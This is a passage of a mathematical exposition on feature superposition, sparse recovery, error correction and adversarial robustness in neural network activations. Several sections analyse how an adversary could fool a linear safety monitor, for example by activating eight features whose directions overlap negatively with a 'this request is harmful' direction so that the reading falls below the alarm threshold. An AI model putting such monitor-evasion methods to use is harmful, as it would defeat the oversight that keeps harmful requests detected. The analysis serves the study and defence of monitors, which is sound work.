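If δ₂ₖ is below 1, the activations uniquely determine the strengths of up to k active features. If two different lists of at most k nonzero strengths gave the same activations, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and produce a sum of length zero, contradicting the left-hand inequality. For on/off patterns, the same inequality implies that the minimum distance between the activations of different patterns is at least √(1 − δ₂ₖ).

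Even when the strengths are unique, we still need a way to find them. Searching for the list with the fewest nonzero entries is NP-hard in general, so Candes and Tao instead choose the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that reproduce the activations. A linear program can find this list. They proved that this method exactly recovers every list with up to k nonzero entries if, for example, δₖ + δ₂ₖ + δ₃ₖ is less than 1/4.

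A small example shows how this differs from a linear readout. Three features are stored as directions in a plane, two along the axes and one along the diagonal between them. If only the diagonal feature is active, at strength 1, linear readouts along the axes each give 0.71, although both of those features are absent. The optimiser instead picks the strengths that reproduce the whole state with the smallest total. Strengths of 0.71 on both axes would reproduce it, but they add up to 1.41, while the diagonal alone needs only 1, so the optimiser returns just the diagonal feature.

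*Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) shows that random directions satisfy the isometry condition with high probability once m is of order k log(n/k). *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk, Price and colleagues, 2011) proves that no scheme can reduce this number of dimensions by more than a constant factor, even with random measurements. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) points out that the limit is on information, so it applies even to decoders with unlimited computing power. The limit assumes that recovery must remain approximately right when the strengths of the other features are not exactly zero. Without that requirement, and with perfect precision, 2k dimensions would be enough, since any 2k directions in general position are linearly independent.

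The number of features that can be active at once depends heavily on the constant in front of k log(n/k). In our layer, a constant of 1 would allow about 545 active features, while a constant of 10 would allow only about 40. Candes and Tao's results show how wide the uncertainty can be. For random directions that outnumber the dimensions two to one, they proved recovery only when at most 0.023% of the features are active, which is one feature out of 8,192 in 4,096 dimensions. In their simulations, recovery worked up to about 17%, or about 1,390 features. But simulations test only a sample of active sets, so they cannot rule out rare failures.

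Coherence is easier to check than restricted isometry because it involves only pairs of directions, but it certifies far fewer active features. The calculation at the start of this section shows that δₛ is at most (s − 1)μ. By the Welch bound, μ is at least about 1/√m when n is much larger than m, so coherence cannot certify more than about √m/2 active features, or 32 in our layer. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls this limit the square-root bottleneck.

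### One linear readout for every active set

A simple probe does not solve an optimisation problem but applies the same linear readout to every input. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, ask how wide a layer must be for such readouts. Every readout has to return its feature's strength to within ε, for every input with at most k active features and strengths between −1 and 1. The designer may choose the feature directions wᵢ and the readout directions vᵢ freely and independently. They show that a width of order k² log n is enough for a fixed ε, and that a width of order

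(k²/log k) · log(n/k)

is necessary when n is greater than 5k³/ε².

If each readout uses its feature's own direction and the coherence (the largest overlap between any two feature directions) is smaller than ε/k, then k active features shift any reading by less than ε. A width m of order k² log n/ε² is enough for random directions to meet this condition.

The necessary width is harder to prove, because feature directions can overlap heavily and still be readable. Garg and colleagues start from nearly perpendicular directions, then add a large multiple of one extra arrow to every feature direction and of a second extra arrow to every readout. The feature directions then point almost the same way, but the readings hardly change because the two extra arrows are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the original directions. Only the overlap between one feature's readout and another feature's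 direction has to be small. This freedom largely disappears if all the arrows must have lengths close to 1.

The proof therefore works with the table G of all products vᵢ·wⱼ, which has rank at most m and diagonal entries within ε of 1. Feature j "interferes" with feature i if |vᵢ·wⱼ| > ε/k. The aim is to find a feature that 2k others interfere with. At least k of those would push its reading in the same direction, so activating exactly those k would shift the reading by more than ε while the feature itself is absent, contradicting the requirement on the readouts.

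First, Garg and colleagues apply Alon's bound, which also holds for tables like G, to every group of r = n/(4k + 1) features. If m is below the stated width, each group contains at least one interfering pair.

They then draw a graph with one point per feature and a line between two features whenever at least one interferes with the other. Every group of r points contains at least one line, and Turán's theorem shows that such a graph must have at least n²/(2r) − n/2 lines. Each line stands for at least one large entry in G, so the n rows of G have an average of at least n/(2r) − 1/2 large entries each. This bound equals 2k, so some row has at least 2k large entries, which completes the proof.

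The theorem does not specify its constant, but the calculation behind the Welch bound gives a numerical limit for our layer. If each readout returns its own feature at full strength, at least one row of G has a mean squared overlap of at least about 1/m. For k active features never to shift a reading by as much as ε, almost all entries in that row must be smaller than ε/k. So ε/k must be at least about 1/√m, which limits k to about ε√m. With ε = 0.5 and m = 4096, no choice of directions allows more than about 32 active features.

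The Kerdock directions almost reach this limit. Their overlaps never exceed 1/64, so 31 active features shift a reading by at most 31/64, or 0.48. But the best directions for linear readouts are not the best for telling sums apart. With the Kerdock directions, even an ideal decoder can fail at k = 64, because a particular set of 64 directions from one basis has exactly the same sum as 64 directions from another.

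### Why a bias and an activation function help little

A neuron also adds a constant, the bias, and applies a function such as the ReLU. Garg and colleagues show that the required width still grows almost as k² if this function is monotonic, meaning that a larger input never gives a smaller output. This result covers the ReLU, even though we saw that a ReLU can double the number of features a layer stores when one is active at a time.

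Suppose each feature is either on or off, and a neuron's output is positive exactly when feature i is on. Its weighted sum must then be larger in every state with the feature on than in any state with it off. A threshold on the weighted sum would therefore separate the two cases just as well, so the bias and activation function only set that threshold.

Choosing the threshold freely does not change the argument much. We can scale the readout so that feature i alone gives a reading of 1. Suppose that k other features each shift this reading by more than 1/(k − 1) in the same direction. If the shifts are positive, those k features together raise the reading above 1 without feature i. If the shifts are negative, k − 1 of them lower the reading below 0 even with feature i active, although the reading is 0 when no features are active. No threshold works in either case, and the rest of the proof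 is unchanged. In our layer, the limit rises from about 32 active features to about 64, because the total shift can now approach 1 instead of 0.5.

The encoder of a standard SAE is also a readout of this kind, since it applies one linear map, a bias and a simple function. Escaping the limit takes several steps, such as finding the strongest feature, subtracting its contribution and reading again. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, compared one-step SAEs with two multi-step designs on activations from the language model Qwen3-4B, with at most 32 active features each. Feeding the rebuilt activations back into the model raised its loss by 0.100 with the one-step SAE and by 0.041 with a design that subtracted one feature at a time. The other design, which revised all the feature strengths together, raised the loss by 0.132 after 16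 rounds, more than the one-step SAE did. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very strong features in language models, which distort the readings of weaker features until the strong ones are subtracted. These results show how well each SAE rebuilds the activations, not whether it found the model's true features.

### When the active set is random

Every guarantee so far has covered all possible active sets at once. *Structured random measurements in signal processing* (2014) calls such guarantees uniform and contrasts them with non-uniform ones, under which a random choice of directions will probably work for any one given signal. Ayaz and Rauhut (2010) proved a non-uniform guarantee for sparse optimisation in *Nonuniform Sparse Recovery with Subgaussian Matrices*, and Vompa proves one for linear readouts.

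His lemma takes an active set of k features that somebody has fixed in advance. It then assumes that the feature directions are independent random draws from all directions in the space, and that the strengths are at most 1 and do not depend on the directions. Each readout uses the feature's own direction. All interference stays below (1 − α)ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ 2k/((1 − α)²ε²) · ln(2n/δ).

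Here α is the share of the tolerance that we reserve for noise. For fixed ε and δ, the required width grows as k log n.

The difference from k² log n comes from cancellation. A feature's overlaps with k unrelated features are positive about as often as negative, and each is typically about 1/√m in size. Their sum is therefore typically about √(k/m) in size. A guarantee for every set, however, must allow for k overlaps that all have the same sign and are all unusually large.

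We can compare the two guarantees for a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, with a tolerance of 0.5 and no noise. The bound that Garg and colleagues use for random directions puts the chance of any overlap above μ at no more than n² exp(−mμ²/2), which is 1.3% at μ = 0.125. If no overlap exceeds 0.125, coherence guarantees that four active features can be read, because together they shift a reading by less than 4 × 0.125 = 0.5. Guaranteeing five in this way would require a coherence of 0.1, but about 70 pairs in a typical draw overlap by more than that.

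In Vompa's lemma, we set α to practically zero and the failure probability δ to 1%. The logarithm is then ln(2 × 10⁸) = 19.1, so each active feature requires 8 × 19.1 = 153 dimensions, and 4,096 dimensions are enough for 26 active features. Lowering the failure probability to one in a million reduces this number only to 18. The lemma is somewhat cautious, since the Gaussian approximation that Vompa tested in simulations of smaller codes gives 31 at 1%. Reserving half of the tolerance for noise reduces the lemma's number at 1% from 26 to 6.

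| Directions | Readout | Active sets covered | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Linear | All, by coherence | 4 |
| Random | Linear | One fixed in advance, 1% failure | 26 |
| Kerdock | Linear | All | 31 |
| Any | Linear, own feature at full strength | All | At most 32 |
| Best possible, on/off features at distance 1 | Any | All | Roughly 450 to 2,800 |

The gap between 4 and 26 is thus a property of random directions. A designer could choose directions that guarantee 31 for every set. Training is unlikely to produce such an arrangement by itself, given that typical cross-talk was higher in all 40 trained matrices that Borobia and colleagues measured than in random ones.

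A trained network also has one fixed set of directions, whereas the lemma's probability is over random draws of them. Averaging extends the guarantee to a single code, provided that its inputs activate random sets of features. If each active set fails for at most 1% of random codes, then a random code fails on at most 1% of sets on average, so at least 90% of codes fail on no more than 10% of sets.

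The features active in ordinary text are not chosen at random. *Mathematics of Data Science* notes that treating the active sets of real signals as random is hard to justify. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions, so each strengthens the other's reading. Such overlaps may do no harm on familiar text, but they can cause errors in a readout when a text mentions Christmas in July. The number 26 is therefore an estimate for a random code, and the number for a language model could be higher or lower.

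### When an adversary chooses the active set

Kautz and Singleton already warned that a random code will have "a few bad code-word combinations". In a card file, these are a nuisance that the user can sort out by hand, but they matter much more if somebody is looking for them.

A million features form about 2.5 × 10¹²⁹ sets of 26, so a code that fails on 1% of them leaves an adversary more than 10¹²⁷ bad sets to choose from. To protect every set, we need the failure probability per set to be less than one divided by the number of sets. The logarithm of that number grows roughly as k log(n/k), and substituting it for ln(1/δ) in Vompa's lemma makes the required width grow as k² log n again. An adversary who knows the directions and chooses the active set therefore moves the network from Vompa's regime into that of Garg and colleagues. For our layer, this calculation guarantees that any five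 active features can be read, one more than coherence did, but it can't rule out a bad set of six.

A failure with six active features might affect only one feature in a million. An adversary who wants to corrupt a particular feature needs to activate slightly more than six. Suppose a monitor reads the feature "this request is harmful" along that feature's own direction and raises an alarm above 0.5. Among a million random directions, the eight that overlap most negatively with the harmfulness direction have an average overlap of about −0.07. Activating all eight at full strength lowers the reading of a harmful request from 1 to about 0.44, so the monitor misses it. Activating the eight with the most positive overlaps would raise the reading of a harmless request to 0.56 and cause a false alarm. Eight features picked at random would typically shift the reading by only 0.04.

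An attacker writes text and cannot switch features on one by one. There may be no text that strongly activates the right eight features and still makes the harmful request. The attacker also needs a way to find those features, such as access to the model's weights or many attempts against the monitor. However, features in crowded parts of the space overlap more than random directions do, so fewer than eight might be enough.

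Sparse optimisation would help against this attack in principle, because its guarantee covers every active set, including the ones an adversary picks. It can detect that the eight features are active and account for their effect on the harmfulness reading. This requires the directions of all the features that might be active, and those directions have to satisfy the isometry condition. A linear probe requires only one direction, but it cannot distinguish interference from a change in the feature itself.

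## How large a disturbance can a stored feature survive?

Most recovery results so far assume that the activations are exactly the sum of the active features' arrows. In practice, they always include some disturbance as well, such as rounding errors, a remainder that no known feature accounts for, or a change made by an attacker. Let e be this added arrow and L its length. A linear readout along a unit direction v then returns v·h + v·e, so the disturbance shifts the reading by v·e.

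An adversary who knows v can point e along it and shift the reading by L, the most that any disturbance of length L can do. For random noise, we choose m perpendicular axes with v as one of them. The squares of e's components along these axes add up to L². Random noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so each square is L²/m on average. Random noise therefore typically shifts the reading by L/√m, which is L/64 in our layer with 4,096 dimensions.

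Suppose a harmful request gives a reading of 1 and a monitor raises an alarm above 0.5. An adversary can prevent the alarm with a push of length 0.5. Random noise typically shifts the reading by that much only at a length of 32, where it would hide about one harmful request in six. If we accept only one miss in a million, the noise has to stay below a length of about 6.7. In practice, then, the monitor can tolerate random noise about 13 times as long as the adversary's push, rather than 64 times.

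Protecting many features at once is only a little harder than protecting one. Vompa proves that the noise per activation has to shrink only in proportion to 1/√(log n) to keep all n readings within a fixed tolerance. Among a million readings, the largest shift is typically about L/13.

Interference from other active features also reduces how much noise a stored feature can tolerate. By the estimate from the previous section, k unrelated active features of strength 1 typically shift a reading by √(k/m), as much as random noise of length √k. For example, 25 active features shift it as much as noise of length 5. The variances of interference and noise add, so k such features and random noise of length L together typically shift the reading by about √((k + L²)/m).

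A nonlinear readout doesn't remove the gap between noise and an adversary. The Lipschitz constant Λ of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. For a linear readout along a unit direction, Λ is 1. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, use isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that keeps every function with a limited Lipschitz constant close to its mean with high probability. For Gaussian noise of typical length 1 in m dimensions, the probability that a reading differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2 exp(−mt²/(2Λ²)). With m = 4096, Λ = 1 and t = 0.1, this is less than three in a billion. However, noise can also shift the mean. For example, almost any noise increases a readout that measures the length of the activations.

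### Half the distance is the limit

Suppose a feature with direction w is absent from one activation state, h, and has strength a in an otherwise identical state, h + aw. The two states are a apart, so an adversary can push either one to the midpoint with a disturbance of length a/2. A readout gives the same answer at the midpoint whichever state was disturbed, so its answer is wrong for one of them. Therefore no readout, however complex, can correct every disturbance of length a/2 or more. If a monitor only has to separate strengths above 0.8 from strengths below 0.2, the same argument gives a limit of 0.3.

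This argument doesn't depend on the other features, so removing their overlap cannot raise the limit above a/2. If all directions are perpendicular, the limit is exactly a/2, because each additional difference between two states increases the distance between them. Overlap can lower the limit. For example, if two features of strength 1 have an overlap of 0.6, the state with only feature 1 on and the state with only feature 2 on are √(2 − 1.2) ≈ 0.89 apart, which reduces the correction radius from 0.5 to 0.45.

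Small overlaps between feature directions can greatly reduce the disturbance a linear readout tolerates, even when they don't affect an ideal decoder. The Kerdock directions, for example, have overlaps of at most 1/64. If features are either on or off and at most 16 are on, two different patterns differ in s features, where s is between 1 and 32. The squared distance between their states is at least s(1 − (s − 1)/64), which is never below 1 in that range. The ideal decoder's correction radius is therefore 0.5, the same as for perpendicular directions. But 16 active features can add as much as 16/64 = 0.25 to the linear reading of an absent feature. With a threshold of 0.5, the linear readout is guaranteed to tolerate a disturbance of only 0.25.

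Many language models rescale the activations to a fixed length, typically √m, or 64 in our layer. This limits the strength a of each feature, although, as Vompa notes, it leaves the ratio of signal to interference unchanged. If 25 nearly perpendicular features share the length equally, each has a strength of 64/5 = 12.8 and a correction radius of at most 6.4, a tenth of the total length. With 100 active features, the radius is at most 3.2.

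Changing each of the 4,096 entries by 0.1, when a typical entry has size 1, produces a disturbance of length 6.4. If the signs of the changes are random, the reading moves by about 0.1, less than 1% of the feature's strength. But if the feature's direction is spread evenly over the entries and an adversary chooses the signs to match it, the reading moves by 6.4, and nobody can tell whether the feature was present.

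### What redundancy buys

The limit of a/2 assumes that two states can differ in one feature alone. That assumption fails if a network stores the same information several times, so redundancy might let a feature survive a larger disturbance.

Suppose the network spreads the feature over r perpendicular directions but keeps its total strength at a. Each direction then has strength a/√r, and the distance between "on" and "off" is still √(r · a²/r) = a, because the r parts add up to a single vector of length a in a new direction.

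Storing r copies of a feature, each at full strength a, increases the distance to √(ra²) = a√r, so nine copies triple the correction radius. They also multiply the feature's energy (its squared length) by nine. A single direction at triple strength would have the same energy and the same correction radius, so the gain comes from the added energy rather than the copying.

This calculation limits only the total length of the disturbance, and the effect of redundancy depends on what is limited. The table assumes that the feature's presence must be distinguished from its absence, each direction is a single entry of the activation list, and the strength is 1.

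| What is limited | Feature in one entry | Spread over r entries, total strength 1 | r copies of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total length of the disturbance | Below 1/2 | Below 1/2 | Below √r/2 |
| Change in every single entry | Below 1/2 | Below 1/(2√r) | Below 1/2 |
| Number of entries changed by any amount | None | Fewer than r/2 | Fewer than r/2 |

Spreading a feature over many entries makes it more fragile if an adversary can change every entry slightly. With 4,096 entries, changing each by 1/128 is enough to corrupt the feature. Spreading makes the feature more durable if only a few entries fail completely.

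The readout also has to suit the type of error. With three copies of strength 1, a readout that adds up the copies withstands any disturbance of length less than 0.87, while a majority vote can fail at 0.71, because an adversary can push two copies by 0.5 each. If a single copy changes by 10, the sum can give the wrong answer, but the majority vote is still right.

### Errors in a few entries

Candes and Tao developed their linear program for this last type of error. A linear map A turns a message f of q numbers into a longer list of m numbers, and an unknown error e changes some of the entries by any amount. The decoder receives y = Af + e and picks the message g that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the entries of y − Ag. If A simply repeats one number, this rule picks the median of the copies, which does not depend on how far off the outliers are.

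This uses the same method as recovering sparse feature strengths. Some matrix F satisfies FA = 0, and applying it to the received list y removes the message, leaving Fy = Fe. The remaining problem is to find the sparse list e from fewer measurements than it has entries.

No decoder can recover every message if half the entries are wrong, because a vector with half its entries from one codeword and half from another fits both messages equally well. Candes and Tao proved recovery only for far smaller fractions of errors. For random maps with m = 2q, the proven and simulated limits are those given earlier for twice as many directions as dimensions. Longer codes tolerate more errors. With m = 4q, the guarantee covers errors in 0.036% of the entries, which allows one wrong entry in a codeword of 4,096. In simulations, the program recovered the message every time with up to about 34% of the entries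 corrupted, but the errors were placed at random.

Wang, Xu and Tang (2010), in *The Limits of Error Correction with lp Decoding*, found that when an adversary chooses the errors, the exact limit for random codes much longer than the message is 23.9% of the entries. The adversary picks a second codeword and copies its values into the entries where the two codewords differ most. The program returns a wrong message once these entries account for more than half of the summed absolute difference between the codewords. The differences follow a Gaussian distribution, and in a long list of Gaussian numbers, the 23.9% that are largest in absolute value make up half of the total absolute value.

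If the positions and signs of the errors don't depend on the code, the same program can correct any share of errors below 100%, provided the code is long enough, so random errors are again easier to correct than worst-case ones. Replacing the absolute values with their pth powers, for p below 1, raises the limit against an adversary towards 50% as p approaches 0, but makes the optimisation hard to solve.

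Real activations also contain small errors everywhere. Candès and Randall (2006), in *Highly Robust Error Correction by Convex Programming*, consider codewords with large errors in some entries and small errors, such as rounding errors, in all of them. With a suitable code, their decoders recover the message almost as accurately as if the large errors had not occurred.

Unlike these codes, which store fewer numbers than the list has entries, a layer in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions. Sparsity can let the layer do this and still correct errors. A corrupted entry acts like one more active feature, whose direction is that entry's axis. A sparse optimiser that knows the feature directions can therefore search for features and errors together, among n + m directions. If this larger set satisfies the isometry condition, the guarantee for k active features also covers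 any mixture of active features and corrupted entries totalling k.

### Analog codes

Some experimental chips multiply by a weight matrix using electrical currents through an array of memory cells. Drift and imprecise programming cause small errors in nearly every cell, and stuck or shorted cells cause rare large ones (Jiang, 2024, *Analog Error-Correcting Codes*). Networks often tolerate the small errors but not the large ones. *Analog Error-Correcting Codes* (Roth, 2020) presents codes for this situation. Every entry of the output may be off by up to δ, and a few entries, called outliers, may also have an added error of any size. A decoder must find every outlier whose added error exceeds a threshold Δ, without flagging entries that have only the small error.

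Even simple repetition needs a threshold of 4δ for locating an outlier. Suppose δ = 1 and three copies of a number read 3, −1 and 1. The true number may be 0, with small errors of −1, −1 and 1 and an outlier of 4 in the first copy, or it may be 2, with small errors of 1, 1 and −1 and an outlier of −4 in the second copy. No decoder can tell which copy is faulty. If the outlier is any larger than 4, a decoder can identify the faulty copy.

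For other codes, the threshold depends on how concentrated a codeword can be. We sort the entries of a codeword by absolute value and divide the largest by the entry in place 2t + 1. Let H be the largest such ratio among all codewords. Roth proves that a decoder can locate up to t outliers exactly if

Δ ≥ 2(H + 1)δ.

A large H means that some codeword has a few big entries and is small everywhere else. Small errors can hide the small entries, so the big ones look like outliers. Repetition has the lowest possible value, H = 1, so its threshold is 4δ and it can locate outliers in any minority of the copies.

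Repetition stores little for the number of entries it uses, and Roth's results show how the threshold rises as the code stores more. For one outlier among 4,096 entries, the thresholds are as follows.

| Numbers stored in 4,096 entries | Threshold Δ that is enough, in units of δ |
|---|---|
| 1,365, each at least three times | 4 |
| 2,048 | 8 |
| 4,030 | 250 |
| 4,094 | 6.8 million |

A code with a threshold of 4δ can store at most a third as many numbers as it has entries. *Sharp Bounds and New Constructions for Single-Error Detection and Correction* (Li, Jian and colleagues, 2026) proves that with only two redundant entries, the threshold is at least δ/sin²(π/2m), which grows as m², so the last row is the best possible. The paper also shows that if the code only has to detect that some entry is wrong, without locating it, the best threshold for two redundant entries is much lower, at 4,096δ.

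The redundant entries provide a set of checks, and an error in one entry shifts these checks along a direction specific to that entry. To locate the error, a decoder has to distinguish these directions, which is harder when they overlap more. Li and colleagues use a bound under which a decoder can locate an outlier larger than 2mδ/√(1 − μ²) if the m directions have coherence μ. By the counting argument for nearly perpendicular directions, 4,096 directions with a coherence of 0.9 fit into 23 dimensions, so 23 redundant entries are enough to locate an outlier above about 18,800δ.

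Roth, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Height Profile of Analog Error-Correcting Codes* that the minimum distance, counted in entries, determines how many outliers such a code can correct but not how large they have to be. Their method computes H by solving linear programs. A general code with 4,096 entries requires about 16.8 million of them for one outlier and about 47 trillion for two. Checking an arbitrary trained layer this way would be impractical even if its activations formed a linear code.

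These results apply much better to broken hardware or disabled neurons than to hostile prompts. Changing a prompt can alter every activation in a layer, and the changes need not be tiny in most entries. The limit on the disturbance's total length is therefore more relevant to attacks through text.

### From inputs to activations

An attacker of a deployed model normally controls only the input, which the earlier layers turn into activations. If the map from the input to the layer that stores the feature has Lipschitz constant Λ, an input change of length ℓ changes that layer's activations by at most Λℓ. A correction radius of 0.5 then guarantees safety only for input changes shorter than 0.5/Λ.

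Λ can be large because the layers' stretching factors multiply. Ten layers that each stretch a change by a factor of up to 1.5 can together stretch it by a factor of up to about 58, which shrinks the guaranteed radius from 0.5 to about 0.009. The product is an upper bound, since the change one layer stretches most may not be the one the next layer stretches most. A large Λ also doesn't prove that a particular feature is fragile, because the strongest stretching may occur at other inputs or in directions that the feature's readout ignores.

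Once random noise in the input has passed through several layers, it is no longer random with respect to the features, because those layers compute features from it. For small changes, we can still compare it with an attack. Let g be the gradient of the reading with respect to the d numbers of the input. An adversary who changes the input by a length ℓ can shift the reading by about ℓ‖g‖, while random noise of the same length shifts it by about ℓ‖g‖/√d. The adversary's shift is still larger, by a factor of about √d, which now depends on the dimension of the input.

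For text, it is unclear what counts as a small change. Swapping a word for a synonym hardly changes the sentence's meaning, but it replaces the word's whole embedding, which may move the input a long way. A guarantee that covers only small changes to the embeddings may therefore not cover a simple rewording.

### What robustness costs in parameters

A network could keep its readings stable by keeping Λ small, but this may require a larger network. Bubeck and Sellke consider N training examples, each with d input numbers and a noisy label, and a network with P parameters. If the network fits the labels more closely than their noise level, then, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely it fits,

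Λ ≥ √(Nd/P).

Fitting N labels takes roughly N parameters, but fitting them while keeping Λ from growing takes roughly Nd.

The proof starts with one fixed function and N labels of +1 or −1 chosen by coin flips. By isoperimetry, the function is usually so close to its mean that there is at least one of the two values that it takes with probability at most about exp(−d/Λ²). The chance that it matches all N labels is then at most about exp(−Nd/Λ²). A network with P parameters can represent roughly exp(P) noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For any of them to have a reasonable chance of matching all the labels, P must be at least about Nd/Λ², and solving for Λ gives the law.

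Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. In those experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The images have 784 pixels but vary in far fewer ways. If their effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law predicts that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, it predicts 10 to 100 billion, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative because it depends on guesses about the effective dimension and the noise.

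Suppose a safety monitor is a probe with 350,000 parameters, trained on 10,000 conversations that are each represented by 4,096 numbers. If the probe fits even the mislabeled conversations, the formula gives a Λ of about 11. For some inputs, an activation change of length 0.1 could then shift the probe's output by about 1. Training a large network first and compressing it into a small probe would hardly help, since Bubeck and Sellke show that this improves the trade-off by at most a factor logarithmic in the large network's size.

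However, *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives a version of the theorem with explicit constants, in which the lower bound on Λ contains a factor of 1/512. With that factor, the bound for our probe falls below 1 and is uninformative. The law describes how robustness scales with size, but it can't show that a given monitor is fragile.

The result also assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, although *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends it to inputs that do not. More importantly, it assumes that the network fits the noise in its labels. Bubeck and Sellke note that the conclusion might not apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level. A probe that does not fit its mislabelled examples may therefore be both small and robust.

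*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) studies a stricter task for ReLU networks. The network must give the correct label at every point within distance ρR of each training example, where R is half the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. R is the input-space counterpart of a code's correction radius. The task is impossible when ρ is above 1, because the neighbourhoods of two examples with different labels can overlap. At ρ = 1, no continuous function can do it.

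They prove that the first hidden layer may need at least ρ² · min(N − 1, d) neurons. For a million examples with 1,000 input numbers each, protecting half of the possible radius can require 250 neurons, and protecting 90% of it, 810. The next table gives their bounds on the total number of parameters for the same example, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Protected share ρ of the half-distance | Parameters that are enough |
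|---|---|
| Up to 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 |
| 0.006 | 450,000 |
| 0.5 | 63 billion |

The radius in the first row requires no more parameters than memorising the labels without protection. Kim and colleagues conclude that robustness needs relatively few extra parameters when the radius is small, but in this example the radius that needs none is a few billionths of the half-distance. At ρ = 0.5, their lower bound is only about 250,000 parameters, while the number they can prove to be enough is 63 billion, so the number a large radius actually requires remains very uncertain. The bounds also have to hold for the hardest set of examples, and real data may be easier. Robust memorisation protects only the surroundings of the training examples, and a harmful request in a new wording may lie outside all of them.

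## Do attacks on trained networks exploit interference?

The limit of half the distance applies to disturbances of the activations, and overlap between features can only lower it. An attacker changes the network's input, however, and overlap can make the same change of input disturb the activations much more. Suppose the input is a list of n feature strengths, and a layer stores them along n directions of length 1. If an attacker changes the strengths by δ₁, …, δₙ, the linear reading of feature i changes by

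Σⱼ δⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ).

If all directions are at right angles, only δᵢ affects the reading of feature i, so a change of total length ℓ shifts the reading by at most ℓ. If directions overlap, changes to the other entries also have a small effect, and the best attack changes each entry in proportion to its overlap with feature i. For evenly spread directions (a tight frame), the squared overlaps with feature i, including its overlap of 1 with itself, add up to n/m, so the best attack shifts the reading by ℓ√(n/m). That is 2.2ℓ for 100 features in 20 dimensions and about 16ℓ for a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

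Elhage and colleagues tested this on their toy networks with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network fail. The changes were at most 10% as long as an average input. Following the gradient of the error often failed to find good attacks, because most ReLUs were outputting zero and the gradient vanished, so the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. This fits the formula, in which the squared shift is proportional to n/m. More training data would not solve the problem, since superposition can minimise the average error on sparse features even with unlimited data.

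They hesitated to extend this to real networks, because adversarial examples have good explanations that do not involve superposition. But they noted that if superposition were the main cause, robust networks should perform worse on clean inputs and be easier to interpret.

### Changing superposition and robustness in toy networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained 30 toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They varied how often each feature was active, from always to 10% of the time, which changed how many features the networks stored per dimension. Their main attack added a little noise to the input to avoid vanishing gradients, then took one step along the gradient. Vulnerability, measured relative to a network whose features were always active, rose as superposition increased. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues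 used, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs under attack, which could produce the trend by itself. Gorton and Lewis argue that this is unlikely, because fewer ReLUs transmit an attack when fewer features are active, so sparse inputs should make a network look more robust.

Vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged their features in antipodal pairs. This may be because each feature then overlaps with only one other, so the attacker cannot add up many small overlaps.

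They also changed robustness and observed the effect on superposition. They did this with adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacked inputs but still has to produce the correct output. Networks trained on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs stored fewer features per dimension than networks trained without attacks. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about half as large. Both groups of networks trained on equally sparse data, so sparsity cannot explain the difference. Elhage and colleagues had also tried adversarial training, but could eliminate superposition only with attacks 80% as long as the input.

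However, the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

Elimadi (2026) tested which features adversarial training removes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*. He used the same toy networks but made 30 of the 100 features strong (strengths up to 6) and 70 weak (strengths up to 0.2). At all four sparsity levels he tested, the adversarially trained networks dropped all 70 weak features and no strong ones. At the two highest sparsity levels, networks with ordinary training kept all 100 features.

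This result may have little to do with interference. The attacks were 10% as long as an average input, or about 0.9 or more at these feature strengths. A feature of strength 0.2 has a correction radius of at most 0.1, even in a dimension of its own, so no arrangement could have protected the weak features. The 30 remaining features also shared 20 dimensions, so they were still in superposition. The experiment does suggest that adversarial training might remove a weak safety-critical feature instead of protecting it.

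### Predicting the attack from the feature directions

If attacks exploit interference, researchers should be able to calculate them from the feature directions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) did this for a small classifier in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. The classifier's input contains separate pieces of evidence for each of n classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network compresses the evidence into m dimensions and then computes a score for each class. The input determines the correct class, so they could recalculate it after every attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

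For simplicity, let each class have a single piece of evidence xᵢ, stored along the direction wᵢ. The activations are h = x₁w₁ + … + xₙwₙ, and the score of class c is v_c·h. To turn the answer from class s to class t, the attacker has to increase the difference between their scores, (v_t − v_s)·h. A change δ to the input increases it by

Σᵢ δᵢ wᵢ·(v_t − v_s).

This is the inner product of δ with a list g whose entries are gᵢ = wᵢ·(v_t − v_s). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, and it reaches this maximum only if both lists point the same way. The best attack of length ℓ is therefore

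δ = ℓ g/‖g‖.

The trained networks stored and read out each class along nearly the same direction. So an attack should change the evidence for each class in proportion to its direction's overlap with that of t minus its overlap with that of s. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, only the evidence for s and t changes.

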